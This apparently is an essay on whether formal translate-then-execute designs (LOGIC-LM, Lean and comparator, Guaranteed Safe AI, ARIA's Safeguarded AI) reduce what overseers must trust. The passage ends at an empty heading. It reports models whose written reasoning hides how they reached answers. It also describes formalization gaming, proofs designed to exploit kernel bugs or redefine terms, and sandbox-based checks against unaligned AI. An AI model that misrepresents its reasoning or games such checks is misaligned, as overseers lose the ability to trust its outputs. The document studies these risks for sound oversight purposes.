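# Whether translate-then-execute designs shrink the unverified part of AI reasoning or only move it

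## How translate-then-execute systems work and what they guarantee

In a translate-then-execute system, a language model rewrites a question in a formal language, such as logic or program code. A conventional program, called the executor, then computes the answer from that translation. The executor may be a logic solver, a code interpreter or a proof checker. Researchers have built such systems for word problems, logic puzzles, planning and mathematics, and *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) lists policy checks at Amazon Web Services among the deployed uses.

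Translate-then-execute systems are attractive for human oversight because the executor follows fixed rules. It returns the same answer whenever it receives the same formal statements, so anyone can check its answer by running it again. No comparable check covers the translation into those statements. It is therefore disputed whether the design reduces what an overseer must take on trust or only moves it.

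### The problem the design answers

A language model told to think step by step writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before its answer. These steps may not explain the answer, even though they appear to, because nothing forces the answer to follow from them.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) gather evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the prompts contained example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the pattern pointed to wrong answers, but their written explanations never mentioned the pattern. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal activity as it solved a trigonometry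 problem after the prompt hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing the intermediate value 0.8 because that value leads to 4.

How often this happens is less settled. When researchers planted an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues relay a warning that such tests can overstate the problem, and they think the stated steps matter more on hard tasks, where the model needs them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes models trained to reason at length as more faithful than others but far from perfect. Current models may do better than those of early 2025, but a better rate would still not provide the guarantee that the translate-then-execute design was meant to supply.

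### Translation, execution and reading back

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that prompts a model to break a question into smaller questions, written as comments in English, and to write code under each comment. An interpreter or planner, not the model, then runs the code to produce the answer.

In one of their examples, a short story says that Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The task is to determine how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes two formal facts, that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. A small inference engine has a table of family rules, including the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. The engine, rather than the model, combines the two facts and returns "grandson".

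*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to logic problems in three stages. First, a model translates the problem into facts, rules and a query. A solver then works on the translation. For problems in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if"), the solver is a program called Prover9, which determines whether the premises make a conclusion true, make it false or leave it unknown. Finally, a set of rules or another language model turns the solver's output back into an ordinary answer.

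Both systems improved accuracy at the time. When Lyu and colleagues removed the interpreter and let the model finish the calculation itself, accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems fell from 72.3% to 21.5%. Models in 2026 do not need that kind of help with arithmetic, so the accuracy results are mostly of historical interest, but the guarantee is still relevant. Pan and colleagues wrote that the reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct".

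The executor provides very little evidence about whether the condition holds. It rejects text that breaks the grammar of the formal language, but a grammatical formula can still misstate the problem. Pan and colleagues fed the executor's error messages back to the model so it could try again. On a set of expert-written logic problems, this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that executed from 79.9% to 85.8%. Among those that executed, the share giving the right answer fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%.

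The guarantee also covers only questions whose translations run. On law-school admission puzzles, 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran on the first attempt. The system answered the rest with ordinary chain of thought, so about two thirds of its answers to these puzzles had no guarantee.

### A worked example

Suppose a site has the rule "No contractor may enter the lab unless escorted", and the record contains one fact, "Dana, a contractor, was escorted." The question is whether Dana was in the lab.

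A model first has to choose predicates, which are formal labels for properties. Three will do: Contractor(x), Escorted(x) and InLab(x). A correct formula for the rule is then

∀x (Contractor(x) ∧ InLab(x) → Escorted(x))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The formula means that for every x, if x is a contractor and x is in the lab, then x has an escort. The facts become Contractor(dana) and Escorted(dana), and the query is InLab(dana).

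The solver looks for a proof of the query and a proof of its opposite, and finds neither. Dana may have gone to the lab with the escort, or the two may have gone only to the canteen. Both possibilities fit the rule and the facts, so the solver is correct to return "unknown".

Now suppose that the model swaps two of the predicates:

∀x (Contractor(x) ∧ Escorted(x) → InLab(x))

This formula means that every contractor with an escort is in the lab. Dana is a contractor and has an escort, so the solver derives in one valid step that Dana is in the lab and returns "yes".

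| Formula for the rule | Could Dana have been in the lab? | Could Dana have been elsewhere? | Solver's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Reversed | Yes | No, this contradicts the formula | Yes |

Running the solver again, or running a different one, would not expose the mistake, because both formulas are grammatical, use the same predicates and symbols, and trigger no error message. Only comparing the formulas with the English sentence would reveal it.

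That comparison takes judgment even in a case this small. The English rule is about permission ("may enter"), while the correct formula describes what happened, so using it assumes that people followed the rule. The assumption doesn't change the answer here, which is "unknown" either way. But it would determine the answer if the question were whether some other contractor in the lab had an escort.

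Reversals of this kind were common in the early systems. Pan and colleagues give an example from a puzzle about five golfers, whose places are numbered from 1 for first to 5 for last. Dan finished above Eve, but GPT-4 wrote "Dan > Eve", which puts him behind her. The solver accepted the constraint and returned a wrong answer. Lyu and colleagues examined 100 errors on family-relation stories and found that in 41% of them the model had written a relation backwards, such as "mother" for "daughter".

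### Lean, theorem statements and specifications

A solver searches for an answer, while a proof checker only tests whether every step of a finished proof obeys the rules of a logic. Much of the work on machine-checked mathematics uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. People and models can write Lean proofs with tactics, which are programs that search for the next steps. The tactics need not be trustworthy, because a small core program called the kernel checks what they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

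A Lean theorem has two parts. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, give an example about prime numbers that begins:

`theorem primes_unbounded (n : Nat) : ∃ p, Prime p ∧ p ≥ n := by`

The theorem's name comes first, then `(n : Nat)` introduces an arbitrary natural number n. The part after the next colon is the claim to be proved, which is that there exists (∃) a prime number p at least as large as n. Everything before `:=` is the theorem statement, and the proof follows `by`. If the kernel accepts the proof, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can read the statement and skip the proof.

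The contractor example fits the same mold. With the three predicates declared, this is a complete Lean theorem:

`theorem dana_in_lab (rule : ∀ x, Contractor x ∧ Escorted x → InLab x) (c : Contractor dana) (e : Escorted dana) : InLab dana := rule dana ⟨c, e⟩`

The theorem statement includes the reversed rule as a hypothesis, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The proof establishes that Dana was in the lab *if* the reversed rule and the two facts hold. This is true, but it doesn't help determine what follows from the real rule.

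A statement's meaning also depends on definitions in other files, such as the definition of `Prime`. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of primes, in another proof assistant, Isabelle. The definition of "prime" contained a mistake that meant no number qualified, so the proof established nothing about actual primes.

Axioms also need checking, because the system accepts them without proof and a false one can make anything provable. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which counts as an axiom. The editor's check marks can appear beside a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma elsewhere. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore tells users to run a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and to accept only the three that belong to Lean's standard logic. It also states that Lean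 can show that a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

The Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter tool called comparator for proofs whose source may be trying to cheat, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. A trusted person writes a file containing the theorem statement without a proof. The other party submits a proof, and comparator checks whether the two statements match exactly, including their definitions, and whether several independently written kernels accept the proof. This gives considerable protection, but only if a trusted person wrote the statement. In a translate-then-execute system the model writes it, so comparator has no independent statement to compare with the model's.

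The same issue arises with software specifications, which state what a program must or must not do, for instance that a sorting routine must return its input in ascending order. An executor can prove that a program meets its specification, or test particular runs against it. But whether the specification describes what the customer wanted again depends on the translation.

### Ways an accepted answer can still be wrong

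An answer that has passed through an executor can fail at four places.

The translation may be unfaithful, meaning that the formal statements differ in meaning from the original text, for example because a statement is reversed or a fact is omitted. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) illustrates omission with the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. If the translation leaves out the unstated facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, the solver returns "uncertain", although a reader would conclude that Harry gained knowledge. An unfaithful translation can also let a proof succeed where a faithful one would fail, which researchers call formalization gaming.

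The premises may be false even when the translation is faithful. If the site's log wrongly records that Dana had an escort, a perfect formula contains the same error. Sometimes the model supplies the premises from memory. In one case from Lyu and colleagues, the model gave "Yootó" as another name for Albuquerque, when it is a name for Santa Fe, and the executor could not detect the mistake. Contradictory premises are worse, because in classical logic they imply every conclusion.

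The executor may be faulty. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could lead the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The other bug did affect comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). It came to light when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, that the kernel accepted. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report, according to the passage skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. One independent checker did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in that checker. Honest users seem very unlikely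 to trigger such bugs by accident, but an adversary could search for them deliberately.

Finally, a person or a language model may misread the result. A solver that returns "unknown" about Dana has not shown that Dana stayed out of the lab, but a careless summary could easily imply that it has. In both of the 2023 systems, a language model sometimes read the result. For multiple-choice math questions, Lyu and colleagues had the interpreter compute a number and then asked the model which option was closest, so the last step before the answer was again free-form text.

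These failures do not always produce wrong answers. Pan and colleagues include a problem about the game *The Legend of Zelda* in which one formal fact, on a plain reading of its label, means that the game is a Japanese game company. The answer was still correct because the derivation never used that fact. Testing a system on questions with known answers will therefore miss some bad translations. Extra checking helps but does not guarantee that every error is caught. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems, combined translations by two models with several rounds of auditing and expert review, yet its limitations section still lists misreadings shared by all of them as a possibility.

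### Faithful translation and faithful reasoning

The word "faithful" has two meanings in this literature, which Lyu and colleagues separate in a footnote. Reasoning is faithful when the stated steps are the ones that produced the answer, and a translation is faithful when the formal statements mean what the original words meant. The executor guarantees only faithful reasoning. Without an executor, checking that kind of faithfulness would mean comparing the stated steps with the model's internal process, which nobody can usually see, whereas anyone can compare a translation with its source text.

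The reversed contractor rule has only the first property. The reasoning is faithful because the answer "yes" comes from the formula and the two facts, but the formula states the wrong rule.

Faithful translation is also harder to define. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with software specifications, relies on the intuitive idea of a correct translation. Because natural language is ambiguous, it asks for a faithful version rather than the only one. *FaithformBench* (2026) adds that translations of invalid reasoning must be faithful too. So a translator that silently repairs a bad argument is unfaithful to it, and anyone relying on the check would learn only that the repaired argument works.

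Even a perfect translation would not explain why the model chose it. The model chooses predicates, a reading of "unless" and the direction of an implication through the same hidden computation that made its chains of thought unreliable as explanations. It could have misunderstood the rule, or it could have leaned toward "yes" first and written a formula that produces that answer, much as the model with the trigonometry hint worked backwards from 4. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that "the Translation stage is still opaque".

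The English comments in their system do not fill this gap, since nothing ensures that a comment matches the code beneath it. When the researchers removed the comments, accuracy barely changed on the grade-school math problems, from 72.3% to 72.8%, but fell from 58.9% to 9.3% on the family-relation stories. The comments evidently helped the model write its code in some tasks and made little difference in others, and a reader could not tell which from a single output.

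### Three senses in which the unverified part could shrink

The unverified part of a system is whatever no machine check covers, so an overseer must take it on trust or check it by judgment. The claim that translate-then-execute designs shrink this part can mean at least three things.

The unverified part can shrink in the sense that a person has less to read. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, split the problem of believing such a proof into two questions. The first, whether the proof is a valid derivation, is formal, and a machine can answer it. The second, which theorem it proves, is informal, and a person has to answer it by reading the outstanding assumptions, the theorem statement, and every definition that the statement uses directly or through other definitions, but not the rest of the proof. In this sense, the unverified part shrinks if that material is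 shorter than the reasoning it replaces.

Another argument for these designs is that the part left unverified is easier to judge. A formal statement has one exact meaning within its logic, which avoids the ambiguity possible in a paragraph of argument. A reader who knows what to look for may also find a wrong formula faster than a wrong inference in prose. But most people are unfamiliar with formal notation, and even a short statement can be hard to understand. Only experiments with readers can show how reliably they catch errors.

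The last is that the remaining unchecked part is harder to exploit. Its length and clarity matter most when errors are accidental. If a model, or whoever controls it, gains from a wrong answer, errors will tend to occur where checking is weakest, and the size of the unchecked part matters less than what someone can do with it.

A design can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. The reversed contractor rule is a single line, so there is little to read, but to judge it a reader has to notice which side of an arrow a word is on. A system with a reason to place Dana in the lab would need to change only that line.

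## The case that less is left to check

Supporters of translate-then-execute designs accept that someone still has to check the formal statements, but they argue that this is more manageable than checking everything an AI system produces. The most ambitious version of this argument comes from AI safety research, which applies it to an AI system's actions as well as its answers.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

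*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it will stay within certain limits or an upper bound on the probability that it will not. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states in the model's terms which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world behaves as the model describes.

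One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the system must show that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

In this framework the verifier is the executor, and the world model and specification are the formal statements. Engineers have written such models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that they could do so for something like the world economy. They suggest that language models could write much of the world model as program code, which makes the framework a large-scale translate-then-execute design. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system being verified works.

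Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the world model because it contains the designers' assumptions, which may hold only some of the time. A proof doesn't cover situations where those assumptions fail. They also want the specification to be open because it sets how much risk is acceptable, which they think collective deliberation should ideally decide.

The paper ranks possible verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and only level 10 requires a proof that people can read and check. But a footnote adds that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. People then need to understand only that code, not the proof or the AI system.

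This saves work only if the world model is simpler than the system it helps to check. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much less complex than a program that plays well. They call it an empirical question whether other domains are like this. Chess is also a favorable example because everyone agrees on its rules, whereas "harm", as they acknowledge, is vague. They also acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes for the substitute.

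They also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that any method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone could check a world model of the necessary size.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, is the largest attempt to build these tools that ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded. The original plan, described in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. AI would help write the world model and specification, and would search for the proofs. Dalrymple wrote that teams of humans must audit the models, so people had to be able to understand the modelling language.

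In late 2025 the programme cancelled £18 million of planned work on specialized AI. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme later moved its applications from areas such as power grids and supply chains to cybersecurity. ARIA's overview page, *Safeguarded AI*, says this was partly because developers had made high-risk AI openly available, contrary to the programme's earlier hypothesis that they might not.

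In the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), the new director, Ammann, also accepts that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, but keeps the argument about auditing. As AI produces more proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully. The programme is funding research on tools to help people do this, for instance by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. So even a leading supporter of this approach treats auditing as a problem that still needs research.

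The programme's call for cybersecurity proposals (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026) offers £20 million for three to six teams that will build and verify software and one red team that will attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, a week of attacks and a week of review. ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" because a small kernel can check a proof regardless of who or what found it. The red team is necessary because the specification may be incomplete, or may assume that a real form of attack cannot happen.

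HACMS, an earlier programme run by the US defense research agency DARPA, offers some precedent for expecting good results. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. That is evidence that verification can work when the specification is good, but it doesn't show how well people can audit specifications that AI has written. Safeguarded AI cannot yet provide evidence on that either. According to the call, its first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026, and the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the announcement of the successful teams as forthcoming. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

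### Code and proofs that nobody reads

A similar argument applies to ordinary software. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream by making proofs much cheaper. His example is seL4, the core of an operating system. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

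Formal verification has been taking less effort. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models received only a specification and had to write a program that provably met it. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27% in Lean, and models have become much more capable since.

Kleppmann would be happy for nobody to read the AI-generated code or its proofs. If a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He thinks programmers could come to ignore AI-generated code, as they already ignore the machine code their compilers produce.

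He grants that the difficulty then moves to the specification, since someone has to check that the proven properties are the ones that matter. But he calls this progress, because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". AI could also help with specifications by translating between formal and ordinary language. Subtleties could get lost in translation, but he considers this risk manageable.

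The comparison with writing proofs by hand is about effort, and a specification that takes an afternoon to write can still be wrong. The comparison is also a poor guide to how much reading an overseer avoids. Even before AI, nobody needed to read seL4's 200,000 lines of proof to trust them, because a machine had checked them. The new design saves an overseer from reviewing the AI's code, so the relevant question is whether the specification is shorter or clearer than that code.

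### Fewer steps that can go wrong

These proposals combine several independent arguments. The simplest is that execution errors disappear. A model that reasons in prose can make a mistake at any step, but an executor carries out the formal statements correctly, apart from rare faults, so only the statements themselves can be wrong.

How much this helps depends on how many formal statements there are and how often each is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that errors are independent and that a single error makes the answer wrong. If each of *n* statements is right with probability *p*, all are right with probability *p*ⁿ. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula for a world model that may be wrong at each time step.

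| What has to be right | Chance that each is right | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reasoning steps | 99% | 82% |
| 10 formulas | 99% | 90% |
| 10 formulas | 98% | 82% |

If each reasoning step has a 1% chance of being wrong, replacing twenty steps with ten equally reliable formulas raises the chance of success from 82% to 90%. If each formula is twice as likely to be wrong as a step, the gain disappears. When error rates are low, translation helps roughly when the number of formulas times the error rate per formula is less than the number of steps times the error rate per step.

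The case is much stronger when the reasoning is long. An argument with 1,000 steps, each right 99.9% of the time, has only a 37% chance of being right throughout. If ten formulas were enough to state the problem, the translation would have a slightly better chance even if each formula were wrong 9% of the time. This helps explain why the approach appeals to people working on mathematics and software, where a short statement can need a very long proof.

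Real errors are usually correlated. A model that misinterprets "contractor" will probably make the same mistake in every formula about contractors. For a given error rate per formula, this makes the whole translation more likely to be right. In the extreme case, where ten formulas are always right or wrong together and each has a 98% chance of being right, there is a 98% chance that all ten are right. But errors in prose reasoning can also be correlated, and a model may correct a bad step later. The calculation therefore shows what the gain depends on, but not how large it is in practice.

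If a reader catches and corrects half of the errors in the ten less reliable formulas, each is then right 99% of the time, and the chance that all are right rises from 82% to 90%. Correcting half of the errors in the twenty reasoning steps gives the same improvement. The formal version saves reading time if it is shorter, but review makes it more accurate than the prose only if people catch a larger share of the errors in formulas.

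### Statements that many people can inspect and reuse

Formal statements could help oversight even if they were no shorter than the reasoning they replace, because they make assumptions explicit. Without a world model, an AI system's assumptions are implicit in its training data and in how its developers built it, so outsiders can't easily identify and dispute them. A regulator can, however, object to a particular line of a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries must already state the assumptions behind their safety assessments, which lets regulators and the public challenge them.

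They also expect formal statements to help parties that don't trust each other. A developer could publish a proof that its system meets a specification everyone has examined, and a rival could check the proof without trusting the developer. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries were able to ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing.

However, people can have access to a specification without understanding it. The reversed rule about contractors is completely explicit, yet a group of readers could all miss the mistake. Someone who works at the site is most likely to know that an escorted contractor might be in the canteen, but may not be able to read the formula. Opening a specification to more people will help most if they understand it well enough to apply what they know.

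One specification can also apply to many outputs. Developers have to repeat thorough safety tests for each new AI system, which is expensive and tempts them to cut corners. Dalrymple and colleagues expect each additional system to cost much less to check once there is a satisfactory specification and a scalable way to verify systems against it. If experts spend 40 hours auditing a specification that then applies to 1,000 programs, the audit takes 2.4 minutes per program, so they can be far more careful than if they had to review each program separately.

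The systems that Pan and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues built lack this advantage because they wrote new formal statements for each question, so an audit of one translation did not carry over to the next. The site with the lab could leave less to check each time by having an expert formalize its access rule once and letting the model translate only the facts of each case. But if the expert formalized the rule backwards, the system could give wrong answers about every contractor until someone noticed.

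### Writing the statement before the model acts

The last argument matters most for a model that might try to cheat. If a person writes the formal statement before the model starts work, the model cannot make its task easier by changing what it has to prove. Lean's tools are an example of how this can work in practice.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It then describes four checks, each stricter than the last, and lists what a user still has to trust after each.

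| Check | Additional problems it catches | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem; accidental bugs in tactics | The statement's meaning; that the authors of imported files were honest, ran this check and used no unsound axioms |
| List of axioms | Unfinished proofs elsewhere that the theorem relies on; unexpected axioms | The statement's meaning; the honesty of those authors |
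| lean4checker | Bugs in how Lean keeps track of checked theorems; code that adds a theorem without a check | The statement's meaning; that no author has taken over the computer or changed how Lean interprets the statement |
| Comparator | Attempts to take over the computer or change how Lean interprets the statement | That a trusted person wrote the right statement; the sandbox, the kernel and comparator itself |

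The lean4checker tool reads Lean's stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again, which can expose a theorem that bypassed the kernel the first time. But a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, so an attacker could use one to compromise the computer, and later checks on that computer could not be trusted.

Comparator deals with this threat by isolating the submitted file, called Solution, and comparing it with the user's own file, called Challenge, which holds the trusted statement. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the check has four main stages:

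1. Comparator processes each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can do to the computer, and exports the results.
2. It checks that the theorem statement is the same in both, along with everything the statement refers to.
3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms that the user has permitted, such as the three standard ones.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, through a second kernel called nanoda.

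The second stage matters because the same text can mean different things in different files. If the theorem is that for any number *n* there is a prime at least as large as *n*, a deceptive Solution file could define `Prime` so that every number counts as prime. The theorem would look unchanged but would be trivial to prove, because *n* itself would qualify. Comparator would reject the file because its definition of `Prime` differs from the one in the Challenge file.

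Comparator is fairly new. In December 2025, Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, called it a beta version at best, but thought it was exactly what people needed when AI was supplying proofs of a fixed theorem. Lean has since started a public leaderboard that works this way. New problems go through careful review before they join the benchmark, and comparator checks the submitted solutions automatically. A newer version of Lean's manual also lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk situations that call for comparator.

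Several assumptions remain after this check. Lean's logic has to be sound, and its kernel has to implement that logic correctly. If nanoda is turned on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. This helps, but Kumar's work on the Collatz bug showed that one proof can exploit faults in two checkers at once. Comparator's own code and the sandbox must work, as must the operating system and hardware beneath them. The user must also be able to trust every file that the Challenge imports, and must not have compiled the Solution beforehand, because the Solution could have altered the Challenge. Finally, the statement in the Challenge must be the right one.

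Most of these assumptions are the same for every theorem, so a few specialists can examine them for all users. A user who accepts the shared tools and definitions then has only the statement of each new theorem to judge, however long the proof is. This is probably the best example of what supporters mean by leaving less to check.

The protection weakens if the user leaves part of the statement for the other party to fill in. Comparator allows this for problems that ask for a mathematical object or for a verdict on whether a conjecture is true. In the documentation's example, the challenge is to define a proposition A and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The user wants A to be "true" or "false", but the other party can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial, and comparator will accept it. The documentation therefore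 requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the other party fills in a definition.

The same limit applies to a system that answers everyday questions. If a person formalizes the lab's access rule in advance, a check can confirm that the model used that rule unchanged, but not that it correctly translated the question or the facts about Dana.

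## The case that the problem has only moved

Critics of translate-then-execute designs object that a checked proof only shows how formal statements relate to one another. They rarely doubt that the proof checker works, but a valid proof can still start from statements that describe the world incorrectly or fail to express what people wanted. If most of the danger always came from these two kinds of error, the design addresses the least important part of the problem.

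### Proofs about a model of the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, made this objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes four levels. The first is a property, which is something that should always or never be true. Next are the specification, which describes what a system does, and the implementation, which does it. The last is reality, which is what people care about. He thinks the gap between each level and the next is a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method.

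The lab with the escort rule illustrates the levels. The property is that no contractor is ever inside without an escort. A specification might require the door to open for a contractor's badge only if an employee scans a badge at the same time. The implementation is the program in the door controller. The reality is a corridor where somebody may hold the door open for a colleague. A proof can establish that the program meets the specification and that the specification ensures the property in a model of the building, but not that people don't hold doors open.

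Hatfield-Dodds applied this argument to Guaranteed Safe AI, in which a verifier checks a system against a safety specification and a world model. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he said, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. He still likes formal verification and wants it to be one part of safety research, but he complains that many papers claim too much for it.

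Andrew Dickson makes a more detailed version of the argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes and answers. Dickson writes that proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about simplified and uncertain representations of it. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that its software was free of certain internal faults. The guarantee did not cover the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

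Dickson adds two practical difficulties. A model needs detailed data about the starting state of whatever it describes, and someone has to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. He expects AI to help with proving theorems but thinks many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. If he is right, those earlier steps will make up a larger share of the work as proofs become easier.

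### Conservative models and approved lists

Ammann accepts that a guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but replies that a model can be imprecise without being misleading. It can be deliberately conservative, covering everything the real system might do and perhaps some things it can't. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct without predicting the exact temperature.

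Let *W* be the set of outcomes that can really happen, *M* the set that the model allows, and *S* the set that are safe. A verifier can prove that *M* lies inside *S*. If *W* also lies inside *M*, then every outcome in *W* is safe. The overseer therefore only has to ask whether the model leaves anything out, rather than whether it is accurate.

Translations can be conservative too. The reversed lab rule was not, because it ruled out a real possibility. In classical logic, leaving out a premise can remove conclusions but never add one, so the omission usually leads to an unhelpful "unknown". But leaving out a requirement makes the proof easier and lets bad results through.

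Ammann gives the example of guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people. This could be done without simulating a human body, by checking every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair could let it in. Such a rule would also block some useful gene therapies. It narrows the question a great deal, but the claim that the rule leaves nothing out is still a claim about the world. For instance, a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin could harm people without infecting anyone, so this rule would not be enough for a general DNA screen.

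Conservative models are harder to imagine in other areas. One reader asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that messages shorter than some number of bits can't manipulate people, but admitted that nobody knows a good number.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, also answered Hatfield-Dodds in a comment under Ammann's post. He argued that Hatfield-Dodds had the implication backwards. In his view, formal verification does not make safety easy, but a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and powerful AI systems will find its weaknesses. This is a reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that a system with a proof is safe, which is what Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson dispute.

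Omohundro's reply about DNA synthesis is more persuasive. Hatfield-Dodds had said that verifying whether DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he had never proposed an automatic test for harmful DNA. A biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only need to show that a synthesis machine cannot make anything not on the list.

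This proposal openly moves the difficulty to the board. A program can check exactly whether a sequence is on a list, but the board has to judge the biology. Omohundro describes today's machines as letting anybody synthesize anything, and the proposal would still be a large improvement on that. However, the check won't catch the board's mistakes, and researchers can't make a new sequence until the board has considered it.

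Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the Guaranteed Safe AI paper took shape, but turned down co-authorship because he didn't believe its core claims. He remained unconvinced in a comment under Ammann's post, where he complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the urgent need for guarantees about near-future AI to argue that it is important. He acknowledged that these were often different advocates.

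Ammann's own account of the scope is fairly narrow. It includes power grids and supply chains but excludes safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. That matters for translate-then-execute systems because they also start from natural language. Their task is easier, though, since they need to formalize only one question at a time, not everything a conversation might lead to.

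The two also disagree about monitoring. Ammann wants monitors to compare a running system with its model and switch to a safer backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model matches the system, and the monitor checks whether it still does. But his objection to the word "guarantee" is reasonable, and a commenter who works on the approach agreed that "guaranteed-safe" is a misnomer if the method is one imperfect layer of protection among several.

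Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing his bet. Another commenter thought the charge was unfair because the framework paper was less than a year old. That defence has weakened with time, since the first cybersecurity projects in ARIA's programme were not due to start until September 2026.

### Turning intent into formal terms

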